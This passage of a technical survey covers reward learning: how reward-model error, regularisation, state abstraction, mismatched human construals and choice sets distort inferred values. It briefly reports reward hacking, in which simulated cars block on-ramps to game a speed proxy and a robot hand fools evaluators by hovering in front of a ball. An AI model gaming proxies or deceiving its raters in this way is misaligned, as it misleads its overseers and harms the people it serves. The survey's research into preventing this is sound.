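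A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a policy with high regret if the error falls on an answer that is rare in the data. Suppose a chatbot can give many good answers, each with a true reward of 1, and one harmful answer with a true reward of 0, which makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model scores every good answer correctly but gives the harmful one 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time, for a regret of 1. If the harmful answer were one in a billion, the average error would be about a billionth and the regret would still be 1.

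So for any fixed error, some data distributions are unsafe, and sometimes all of them are. Suppose the allowed error is 1% and there are more than 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. Whatever the data distribution, at least one of these policies must account for less than 1% of the data, so a reward model can overrate it and still pass the test. Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, suggests that a chatbot's answering styles could provide enough such policies, since a harmful answer can be written in any language, or with a cat emoji in place of every space.

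These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box and do not estimate how often it would produce such a reward model. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds by adding a thin spike to the reward at the worst possible state, and they concede that the resulting reward is not natural. A low average error therefore cannot rule out disaster, but nobody has used these results to show that disaster is likely.

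### What regularisation changes

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before reward training. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, and the best policy under it gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(learned reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that, if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the penalised policy does better than the reference, unless the reference was already the best policy under the penalty. But for any fixed error, the mismatch can return if the reference policy makes bad answers rare enough.

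This follows from the formula. A harmful answer with a reference probability of one in a thousand will make up half of the output if the reward model scores it 6.9λ above the rest. If its reference probability is one in a billion, the gap must be 20.7λ. The answer is then a million times rarer, so a mistake in its score hardly affects the average error, yet the mistake needed is only three times as large.

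A different penalty does better here. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the square root of the χ² divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favours rare behaviour. In the same example, the mistake needed grows a thousandfold instead of threefold. They also compare the states a policy visits as well as its choice of action in each state, because small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. If r is the correlation between learned and true reward under the reference policy, they prove that the true reward improves whenever

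gain in learned reward > √((1 − r²) · χ²)

with the gain in standard deviations. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be anywhere else.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a traffic simulator. The true goal was a short total commute, but the cars were rewarded for average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With the best penalty, it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. However, they chose the penalty's strength by checking the true reward, which a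 designer normally cannot do.

### Poor coverage and missing features together

Poor coverage and a missing feature can produce the same wrong reward. Suppose the recommendation system learns from feeds where all four attributes are equal, such as (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4, 4). A learner with features only for revenue and engagement gives each a weight of 2 and predicts every score perfectly. A learner with all four features might arrive at weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0, because any four weights that add up to 4 fit these data equally well. Both learners have zero error on new feeds of the same kind. Optimising either learned reward leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which has a predicted value of 28.3 but a true value of 14.1.

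Adding scores for three well-chosen uneven feeds is enough for the four-feature learner to find the correct weights. Such scores cannot repair the two-feature learner. Comparisons between balanced and extreme feeds would lower its weights and might turn them negative, in which case the system would drive revenue and engagement to zero. A more flexible reward could peak where revenue and engagement both equal 5, but it would give (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) the same score. Once the data include uneven feeds, the missing features also keep the learner's error above a certain level, so it may never reach the small error that Fluri and colleagues' guarantee requires.

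This limits what fresh data can do. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model during optimisation and gives more weight to the kinds of response the current policy produces. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It addresses coverage, but it helps with a missing feature only if retraining can also change the representation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of such shifts in the data assume a fixed representation, so they don't address how features are learned.

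Regularisation has a similar limit. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the reward omits the political cost of some decisions. Optimising this reward without a regularisation penalty lowered the true reward from −12.3 to −29.6. With the best penalty, the true reward rose from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward itself reached −2.7. The penalty prevented the drop but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, and the policy still had no information about political cost.

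## State abstraction: which situations are treated as the same

A *state abstraction* is a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to a group φ(s). The system then works only with the groups. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. An agent walking down it needs to know how far along it is, but not how close it is to either wall, so all positions the same distance along the hallway can share a group. A hallway 10 cells wide and 50 long then has 50 groups instead of 500 states.

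The system must choose the same action in every situation within a group, and it can learn only one reward for each action in that group. Every abstraction therefore loses some distinctions between situations, and the designer hopes that these don't matter. Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked out fairly precisely when they don't, but their results assume that the reward is already specified.

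### When is it safe to merge two states?

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the main proposals into five kinds. Most of them rely on the *Q-value* of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows some policy afterwards. As before, γ sets how much later steps count. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each kind guarantees for planning with a known model and for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of such tasks.)

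| Kind | What merged states must share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reward of every action, and its chance of leading to each group | Planning and Q-learning both find an optimal policy |
| Q^π | The Q-value of every action under every policy | Same |
| Q* | The Q-value of every action under the best policy | Same |
| a* | The best action and its Q-value | Planning finds an optimal policy; Q-learning may never settle, but its top-ranked actions are optimal |
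| π* | The best action | Planning and Q-learning can both end with a worse policy |

The conditions run from strictest to loosest, and any grouping that meets one of them also meets those below it.

A π* abstraction, which merges situations that share a best action, can represent the best policy, but an agent that plans with it may not find that policy. Suppose an agent can go left into a room with ten coins or right into a room with one, and in either room the best action is to pick up the coins. The agent can still go left after the two rooms are merged. But in the merged model, left and right both lead to the same room with the same average payoff, so the agent has no reason to prefer left when it plans.

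Exact matches are rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let merged states differ by up to ε in the optimal Q-value of any action. They prove that the best policy for the groups then falls short of the best policy overall by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

Averaging within groups changes each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an action can look best while being worse than another by up to twice that amount. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, and adding these up contributes the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

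With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent can collect is 10. With a tolerance of 0.01, it loses at most 2 of that, but at 0.05 the bound on the loss reaches 10, so it guarantees nothing. Another bound requires only similar rewards and similar chances of reaching each group, which a designer can check without solving the task. This bound is much weaker, and with 100 states it guarantees nothing unless the tolerance is below about 0.000055.

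### One grouping under two rewards

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a world of four states arranged in a ring, where an agent can stay put or move one state left or right. We can picture the states as rooms and the agent as a robot vacuum cleaner. Rooms 1 and 3 have carpets, rooms 2 and 4 have tiles, and the robot earns 1 for each step on carpet and 0 on tiles. Its sensor detects only carpet or tile, so the robot treats rooms 1 and 3 as the same state, and likewise rooms 2 and 4.

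This grouping loses no reward. The best policy is to stay on carpet and leave tiles, and with γ = 0.9 it earns an average of 9.5 over the four possible starting rooms. The grouping also meets the strictest condition, because merged rooms give the same reward and lead to the same groups.

Now suppose a baby is asleep in room 1. The owner values each step in room 3 at 1 and each step in room 1 at −1, and doesn't care about the tiled rooms. The building is the same as before, but the grouping hides the difference between rooms 1 and 3, which is what matters now. A robot with this sensor behaves identically from opposite starting rooms, so whatever it gains from one start it loses from the other, and every policy averages exactly zero across the starting rooms.

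Raman and colleagues also consider a sensor that detects only whether the agent is in room 3. The best average totals for each sensor are:

| What the robot can distinguish | Carpet reward | Sleeping-baby reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four rooms | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Carpet or tile | 9.5 | 0 |
| Room 3 or elsewhere | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The sensor that is slightly worse for the first reward is far better for the second.

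Ratings from the owner would not fix the carpet sensor. The learned reward would again depend on the mix of data. If three-quarters of the ratings for carpeted rooms come from room 3, the learned reward for carpet is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The robot then stays on the first carpet it reaches and predicts a total reward of 5 from there. The true total is 10 in room 3 and −10 in room 1.

### The circularity

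All five conditions refer to the reward, directly or through Q-values. A designer who knows the reward can use them to decide which distinctions to drop, but in value learning the designer needs the abstraction to learn the reward.

Raman and colleagues' method has the same dependence. It starts with a bank of candidate concepts, such as whether the paddle in a video game is right of centre, and picks a small set that separates states with different Q-values. On standard benchmarks it recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand. But Q-values depend on a reward, and the guarantee weakens quickly if that reward is wrong. An error of up to δ in the Q-values can add 8δ/(1 − γ)² to the bound on the loss. With γ = 0.9, a reward that is off by 0.01 at every step can shift the Q-values by 0.1. This adds 80 to the bound, although no policy can lose more than 10.

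A rough reward learned through an abstraction cannot show whether that abstraction leaves out differences that matter. In the vacuum-cleaner example, a reward learned through the carpet sensor is necessarily the same in rooms 1 and 3, so judged by that reward, the sensor misses nothing relevant. Learning the reward from the full set of states would avoid this problem, but the abstraction would then come too late to reduce the amount of data needed.

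### Keeping whatever affects the dynamics

A designer could ignore rewards and keep every distinction that affects what happens next, but this requirement is too easy to meet if taken literally. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders abstractions from the finest, which keeps every state separate, to the coarsest, which puts all states in one group. The coarsest abstraction meets the requirement because every action leads back to the same group, so the next group is perfectly predictable.

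Somebody has to list the facts that the abstraction must predict, and the dynamics then determine which other distinctions it must keep. If the list includes whether there is a baby in the room, the robot must separate room 1 from room 3. It must then also separate the tiled rooms, 2 and 4, because moving right leads from room 2 to room 3 but from room 4 to room 1.

This protects anything that influences the facts on the list, but not things people care about that have no effect on those facts. The sleeping baby doesn't affect how the robot moves or what its carpet sensor reads, so a robot that had to predict only those would never need to represent the baby. The approach can also be wasteful, since much of what affects the future, like the exact position of every crumb, matters to nobody.

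### Protecting a range of rewards

Another option is to choose a set of rewards that people might plausibly have, and merge two states only when doing so is safe under all of them. Walsh and colleagues use a similar method to transfer knowledge between tasks. Their algorithm solves several example tasks, works out which variables matter in each, and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one. If there are many examples from the same source as the new task, solving the reduced version of the new task still gives an optimal policy under every kind of abstraction except π*. They warn that the variables may be insufficient when there are few examples or the new task is rare. In value learning, a rare task would be a preference that few people hold.

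The choice among the five kinds also matters. In the paper's test world, an agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Changing the colour never helps the agent reach its goal. A Q* abstraction keeps the colour and both coordinates, while an a* abstraction keeps only the coordinates. The a* version is smaller and works just as well for the original tasks, but an agent that used it could never learn that somebody likes blue.

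Only an abstraction that keeps every state separate is safe for every possible reward, because for any two merged states, some reward assigns 1 to one and −1 to the other. Considering a narrower set of rewards allows some merging, but choosing that set requires a judgement about what people might value. For example, if the set consists of all weighted sums of certain features, the designer again has to choose a feature list.

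### Letting a language model choose

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose which parts of a scene matter for a task. The system first turns the scene into a list of objects and properties. GPT-4 then marks the entries relevant to the task, and the robot learns from an image that shows only those. For "something that can hold water", the relevant objects are pans, bowls and containers.

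They tested this in a simulator with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, and asked 18 people to select features for the same tasks. GPT-4's selections led to similar performance and took much less human time. However, the researchers had defined the correct features themselves, and most of the tasks had features that are easy to name. In trials on a real robot, most failures occurred because the captioning software could not describe an object that the vision software had detected, so the object was missing from the list given to the language model.

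A task description also leaves out much of what a person wants. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a user tells a robot to throw away a can and would like it to avoid electronics on the way. Nothing in the instruction suggests that a laptop matters, so an abstraction built from the instruction alone leaves it out. The paper's method looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the person behaves differently although the abstract states are identical, which suggests that the abstraction has merged situations the person treats as different. GPT-4 then proposes preferences that would explain the difference, and if none stands out, the robot asks the user. This method can catch only distinctions that affect how the person behaves in the demonstrations. If the laptop is never near the robot's route, the user has no reason to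 move differently.

A wrong selection does less damage if the system can overrule it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, ask GPT-4o which of the 19 numbers describing a robot arm and its surroundings matter for an instruction. When they deleted the other numbers, the reward model performed poorly, probably because some of the deletions were mistakes. Their preferred version keeps all the numbers and adds a penalty during training:

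penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with sⱼ changed at random) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, and mⱼ is 1 if GPT-4o marked the j-th number as relevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on unmarked numbers, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it. A method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

For value learning, some selection mistakes are worse than others. Keeping an irrelevant number wastes data, while dropping a relevant one can remove something the person cares about. Hwang and colleagues report both:

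| Instructions | Relevant numbers missed | Share of selected numbers that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 21% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 47% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 12% | 30% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many of the irrelevant numbers but did not reduce the more serious error, which rose from 9% to 12%, a change about the size of its standard error. The simulated users cared only about five features the researchers had written down, and the 19 numbers could express all of them. The perfect score for clear instructions therefore doesn't measure how often a real user would care about something else.

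Agents that work with text also have to decide what to keep. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes learned programs that extract facts from each observation and then discard the observation. One program, for fetching objects in a household game, stores where the agent is, where it has searched, where the target is, what the agent is carrying and which stage of the task it has reached. When the researchers hid groups of stored facts, success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by as much as 36.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the stored facts are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the discarded facts are unimportant to people, who may care whether the agent left a drawer open even if it fetched the right object.

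Language models can avoid this circularity because their training text contains a lot of evidence about what people usually care about. The first stage then already contains value judgements, and these come from text by many authors rather than from the person whose values the robot is supposed to learn.

### Thick concepts and the disentangling argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could draw the right categories without value judgements. They discuss concepts such as cruelty and courage, which both describe an act and evaluate it. These are called *thick concepts*, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, carry little description.

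John McDowell argued in 1981 that there is no reason to expect a neutral description of cruelty that would let someone identify cruel acts without understanding why people disapprove of them. He was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. A non-cognitivist might analyse "cruel" as a neutral description plus disapproval. If that were right, one could separate the two parts and identify cruel acts from the description alone.

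It is hard to define cruelty in neutral terms. "Causes suffering" includes a dentist at work and leaves out a vicious joke that its victim never hears. "Causes suffering for pleasure" excludes the dentist, but also the official who lets a family wait all night for news because he can't be bothered to telephone. We could keep adding clauses, but McDowell argues that only someone who understands what is bad about cruelty would know which one to add next. Described neutrally, cruel acts may have nothing in common that other acts lack, which philosophers call *shapelessness*.

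Under this argument, the moral facts still depend on the neutral ones. Two acts alike in every neutral respect, including their motives and circumstances, could not differ in cruelty. A complete neutral description therefore loses no moral distinctions, just as the finest abstraction is safe for every reward, but it is difficult to decide what a shorter description can leave out.

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replies that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must believe. They can accept that no tidy description matches "cruel" and explain this by saying that human attitudes are untidy. What people find funny has no neutral definition either, but few would conclude that jokes are funny independently of anyone's reactions.

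Other critics point out that people learn the word from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new ones, so the examples must have some pattern in common. Defenders of McDowell can agree, but say that only someone who grasps the evaluation can see the pattern. It is also unclear whether shapelessness is specific to value, since "chair" has no neat definition in terms of shapes and materials either, and nobody thinks this makes chairs evaluative.

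The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* separates reductive accounts, which break a thick concept into evaluation and description, from non-reductive ones. A reductive account can survive the argument by making the description vague. For example, a cruel act might be one that is bad because of some feature of a certain general type, where the evaluation helps settle which features count. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the opposing view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick.

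The replies may well succeed in defending non-cognitivism, but they give less support to drawing the categories first and consulting values later. Even on the reductive account just described, evaluation helps determine where the boundary of "cruel" lies, so categories drawn without evaluation will probably misplace it.

### Savage's small worlds

A similar problem arises for preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices, given lists of possible states and consequences. He called such a simplified description a *small world*. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside small worlds.

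A consequence in a small world is a gamble in a larger one. Suppose a day at the sea is worth 12 to someone if the beach is quiet and 4 if it is crowded. On weekdays the beach is crowded a quarter of the time, so the day is worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. At weekends it is crowded three-quarters of the time, and the day is worth 6. A day at the museum is always worth 8, so she prefers the sea on weekdays and the museum at weekends.

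If her small world doesn't mention crowds, no single utility for "a day at the sea" can fit both preferences. She also breaks one of Savage's axioms, which requires her to rank two consequences the same way in every state. Someone who asked her only about weekdays would find her answers consistent, but relying on them would lead to the wrong advice for Saturday.

Refining a small world's description doesn't change how expected utility ranks the options if the utility of each coarse consequence is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer consequences it contains, and if this average is the same in every state. But calculating these averages requires the detailed description that the small world was supposed to replace.

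*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) goes further, arguing that people construct both their small worlds and their preferences. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument that compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. On this view, the beachgoer may have no preference about crowds until she thinks about them. If so, her coarse answer was not an approximation to a finer one.

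Grant and Quiggin (2008) are more hopeful. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, they derive conditions under which a person with limited but growing awareness can still rely on a small world. Her beliefs and preferences must keep the things she is aware of separate from the things she is not. The beach example fails this condition because the crowds she left out depend on the day of the week, which she included. She would struggle to check the condition herself, since it concerns possibilities she has not yet thought of.

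## When the person and the machine divide the world differently

Anyone who assumed the beachgoer was thinking about crowds would have misread her choices. Standard reward learners are prone to the same error, a mismatched concept like the one in the bike-lane example, because they explain people's choices only by what those people want and never by what those people failed to notice. In other examples from Rane and colleagues, people who don't know they are eligible for financial support don't apply for it, and a driver starts to merge into a car she hasn't seen in her blind spot.

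### What people leave out when they plan

Cognitive scientists call the simplified model that a person plans with a *construal*. Someone pulling a coffee table across a living room might think about the table, ignore the couch behind her, and back into it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose construals by weighing usefulness against effort:

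value of construal c = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan she would make if the construal were the whole truth, U measures how well that plan works in the real room, and C counts the things she has to keep in mind. To test this, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. In further experiments, the formula also predicted which obstacles people remembered.

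U depends on what the person values, so people with different values will tend to notice different things. Suppose checking whether a building is unlocked takes 1 unit of effort and would reveal a shortcut to a bakery. Checking is worthwhile for someone who would gain 5 units by reaching the bakery, but not for someone who would gain 0.5. If a person doesn't check, that is some evidence that she doesn't care much about the bakery. Her construal is therefore evidence about her values, at least when she could have noticed what she left out.

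### Inferring the preference and the construal together

Inverse reinforcement learning, the estimation of a reward function from behaviour, usually applies Bayes' rule like this:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T) · P(R)

R is a candidate reward, and T is the true dynamics, meaning the chance that each action leads to each state. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the dynamics as the person construes them, and infer both unknowns:

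P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Consider Alice again, who does not know that she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. Suppose a learner watches her on three mornings in different parts of the city. On two of them the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, both places open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. Assume that either preference is equally likely at the start, and that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 95% of the time. The learner's conclusion depends on how likely it thought it was, beforehand, that she didn't know about unlocked buildings:

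| Prior probability that Alice doesn't know | Inferred probability that she prefers the bakery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 50% | 91% |

The first row shows the standard learner, which assigns a high probability to the wrong preference. Allowing even a small chance of ignorance helps a lot, but the learner also needs the observation from the third morning. Without it, a learner with a 50% prior on ignorance would assign only a 35% probability to her preferring the bakery, because someone who doesn't know about the building goes to the restaurant whichever place she prefers.

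Somebody has to choose the prior and the list of construals it covers. If Alice avoids the bakery because she thinks it is closed on Mondays, a learner that considers only locked and unlocked buildings will misread her again. So with joint inference, the first-stage choice is which descriptions of the world people might have, instead of which description the machine uses.

### Testing the idea on learners and people

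Rane and colleagues tested this in three small grids. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and some 3 × 3 blocks with light blue notches that a walker could pass through. They simulated four walkers, who either understood the notches or thought the blocks were solid, and who preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. In two of the grids, a walker who thought the blocks were solid could not reach the pink goal.

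When the walker understood the notches, the two learners did about equally well. They differed when the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so reached pink in only one of the three grids. The reward-only learner confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink.

One hundred people then saw the same paths and were asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred pink. For three of the walkers, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right, compared with 70% for the hard case. Across the four walkers, the participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the reward-only learner's, although four points are very few for a correlation.

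The instructions had told participants that walkers might not pay attention to the notches and might therefore think a goal was out of reach. The study is good evidence that people can allow for someone else's ignorance once they know what to look for. It doesn't show that they would think of the possibility themselves, and 30% misread the hard case even with the hint. The researchers helped the learner in a similar way by giving it the only two construals that mattered.

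Even a flexible reward may fail to absorb the error. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, using a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave the reward-only learner the driver's true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice, but the best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A fit this poor could warn a designer that something is wrong. Alice's trips would give no such warning, because a mild preference for the restaurant explains them tolerably well.

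Banerjee and colleagues also inferred attention from behaviour in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three attentional biases of a simulated driver. But they assumed the reward was already known, and left inferring attention and reward together to future work.

### How much can a learner lose?

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on the cost of ignoring construals:

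loss ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The loss is the difference in true value between the policy learned with construals and the one learned without them. |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ again sets how much later steps count. The last factor is the sum of the differences between the person's probabilities and the true ones, taken at the state and action where her expectations are furthest from the truth. It is 0 if her probabilities match the true ones and 2 if she is certain of an outcome that never happens.

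If Alice believes an unlocked building is locked, this gives the maximum value of 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The bound therefore rules out no possible difference, and no upper bound can show that harm occurs.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the formula in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* and describe it as tight. In their supporting example, the loss is γ/(1 − γ) times the mismatch, which is a tenth of the bound at γ = 0.9. But with a complete mismatch at this γ, the learner still loses 18 out of a possible 20.

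Their theorem covers a slightly different situation, in which the expert acts in another environment, such as driving a car that handles differently. Alice acts in the same city as the learner but plans with a different map. The two situations match if everything she does turns out as she expected, as when she walks around a building she believes is locked. They don't match for a driver who ignores ice and then slips on it.

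Viano and colleagues propose training the learner against the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of its own, which avoids having to infer the expert's dynamics. In their tests, this beat the standard method when the learner's and expert's dynamics differed a lot, and sometimes did slightly worse when they differed little. The designer still has to estimate how large the difference is.

### Options the person never considered

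People can also understand how the world works but overlook an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the more expensive pack, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

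The mistake enters through the *choice set* C, the list of options the person chose from:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

θ is the parameters of a candidate reward function, r is the reward that function gives each option, and β is how reliably she picks the best one. If she saw only one pack, the formula gives her purchase a probability of 1 for every θ, so we can't learn anything about her values from it. If C also includes the second pack, the same purchase is evidence about her values.

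Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of error on small grids containing lava and a goal, and measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the means differed widely. When the person had overlooked the best option and the robot's list also left out some options she had considered, the mean regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. When the robot's list instead included everything she had considered, the mean was 0.23.

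The difference arises because an incomplete list can make the person's choice look like the worst one available. Suppose she picks the less bad of two routes through lava. If the robot's list of her options omits the worse route but includes several safer ones, the robot infers that she likes lava. Adding the worse route to the list prevents this extreme reversal.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set. This is sensible, but it only reduces the harm, because the peanut robot's choice set was already too large. They also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set, and if the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. That result rarely applies here, because people who overlook the best option usually choose something else.

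### Does a nearly right model of the person suffice?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

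The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that under her true reward she strongly favours tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the dataset. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall difference between person and model. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

The encouraging result is a bound on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)]

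The left side is the expected squared gap between the inferred and true parameters, and the KL divergence on the right measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions. Halving this divergence halves the bound. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount, as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make it more attractive.

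The assumption fails for Alice. When she thinks she cannot reach the bakery, she takes the same route however much she likes the bakery, so the probabilities are flat and no positive c exists. A mismatched concept can therefore remove the condition that would keep the error small.

Hong and colleagues found in experiments that better models of people gave more accurate estimates of their rewards. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made the learner's model match the players' behaviour more closely, its estimate of the pad's location improved. But that location was a single number, and the learner had no other values to confuse it with.

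Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the distance but not how policies rank, while two nearby rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on these rankings, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is compatible with the experiments, because the worst case can be severe even if most cases are mild. The worst case deserves more weight than usual when concepts are mismatched, because people's ignorance is systematic and more data of the same kind will repeat it.

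### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can also be wrong about what it did. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes applying the feedback to what the evaluator believed the system did. The reward would then go to grasping instead of hovering.

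One model represents the person's ontology as a list of features. The true value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of the features it has, and the person's feedback is the same weighted sum of the features she believes it has. A learner that knows her beliefs can recover the true values whenever the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of those she believes she has seen. Suppose she always assumes that a grasped object is undamaged. Her feedback then reveals only the combined value of "grasped" and "undamaged", so the learner can't determine the value of grasping an object and breaking it.

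Nobody can write down a person's features exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a richer list can stand in for hers if her features can be computed linearly from it in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest adapting a large pretrained model to supply the list, though they have not tested this. The drawback of a richer list is that each extra feature may need feedback that separates it from the others.

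### Must concepts come first?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines must share concepts before anyone tries to align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall glass holds more juice than a short one, although both hold the same amount. If the child complains that the shares are unfair, an adult might think the child is greedy, even though both the child and the adult want equal shares.

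Some recent work takes the same position. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that the first task of alignment is to make people's and machines' representations of a situation alignable, though it accepts that current training methods work where the two already share enough. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this order in its method. It starts with a function for each value that scores the options, such as scoring efficiency by travel time, and then builds the agent's value system from these functions.

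The juice example shows that a learner can't interpret a complaint about fairness without knowing what the child believes. That doesn't mean the learner has to finish learning the concepts first. Rane and colleagues' own algorithm infers concepts and rewards at the same time, and Ho and colleagues' formula implies that what people value affects what they notice. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align a robot's visual representation with theirs.

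It would also be impossible to finish fixing a person's concepts before starting to learn their values. *Concept Alignment* cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no amount of pointing will settle which. But a learner needs to settle only the differences that would change what it does, and someone who wants the rabbit fed will be satisfied on either reading.

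But joint inference has a serious problem too. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single dataset just by preferring the simplest combination. Rane and colleagues avoid this by allowing only two construals. The problem also affects direct judgements of states, because people may rate a state highly for what they expect it to lead to, and those expectations depend on their construal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in its main example, even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

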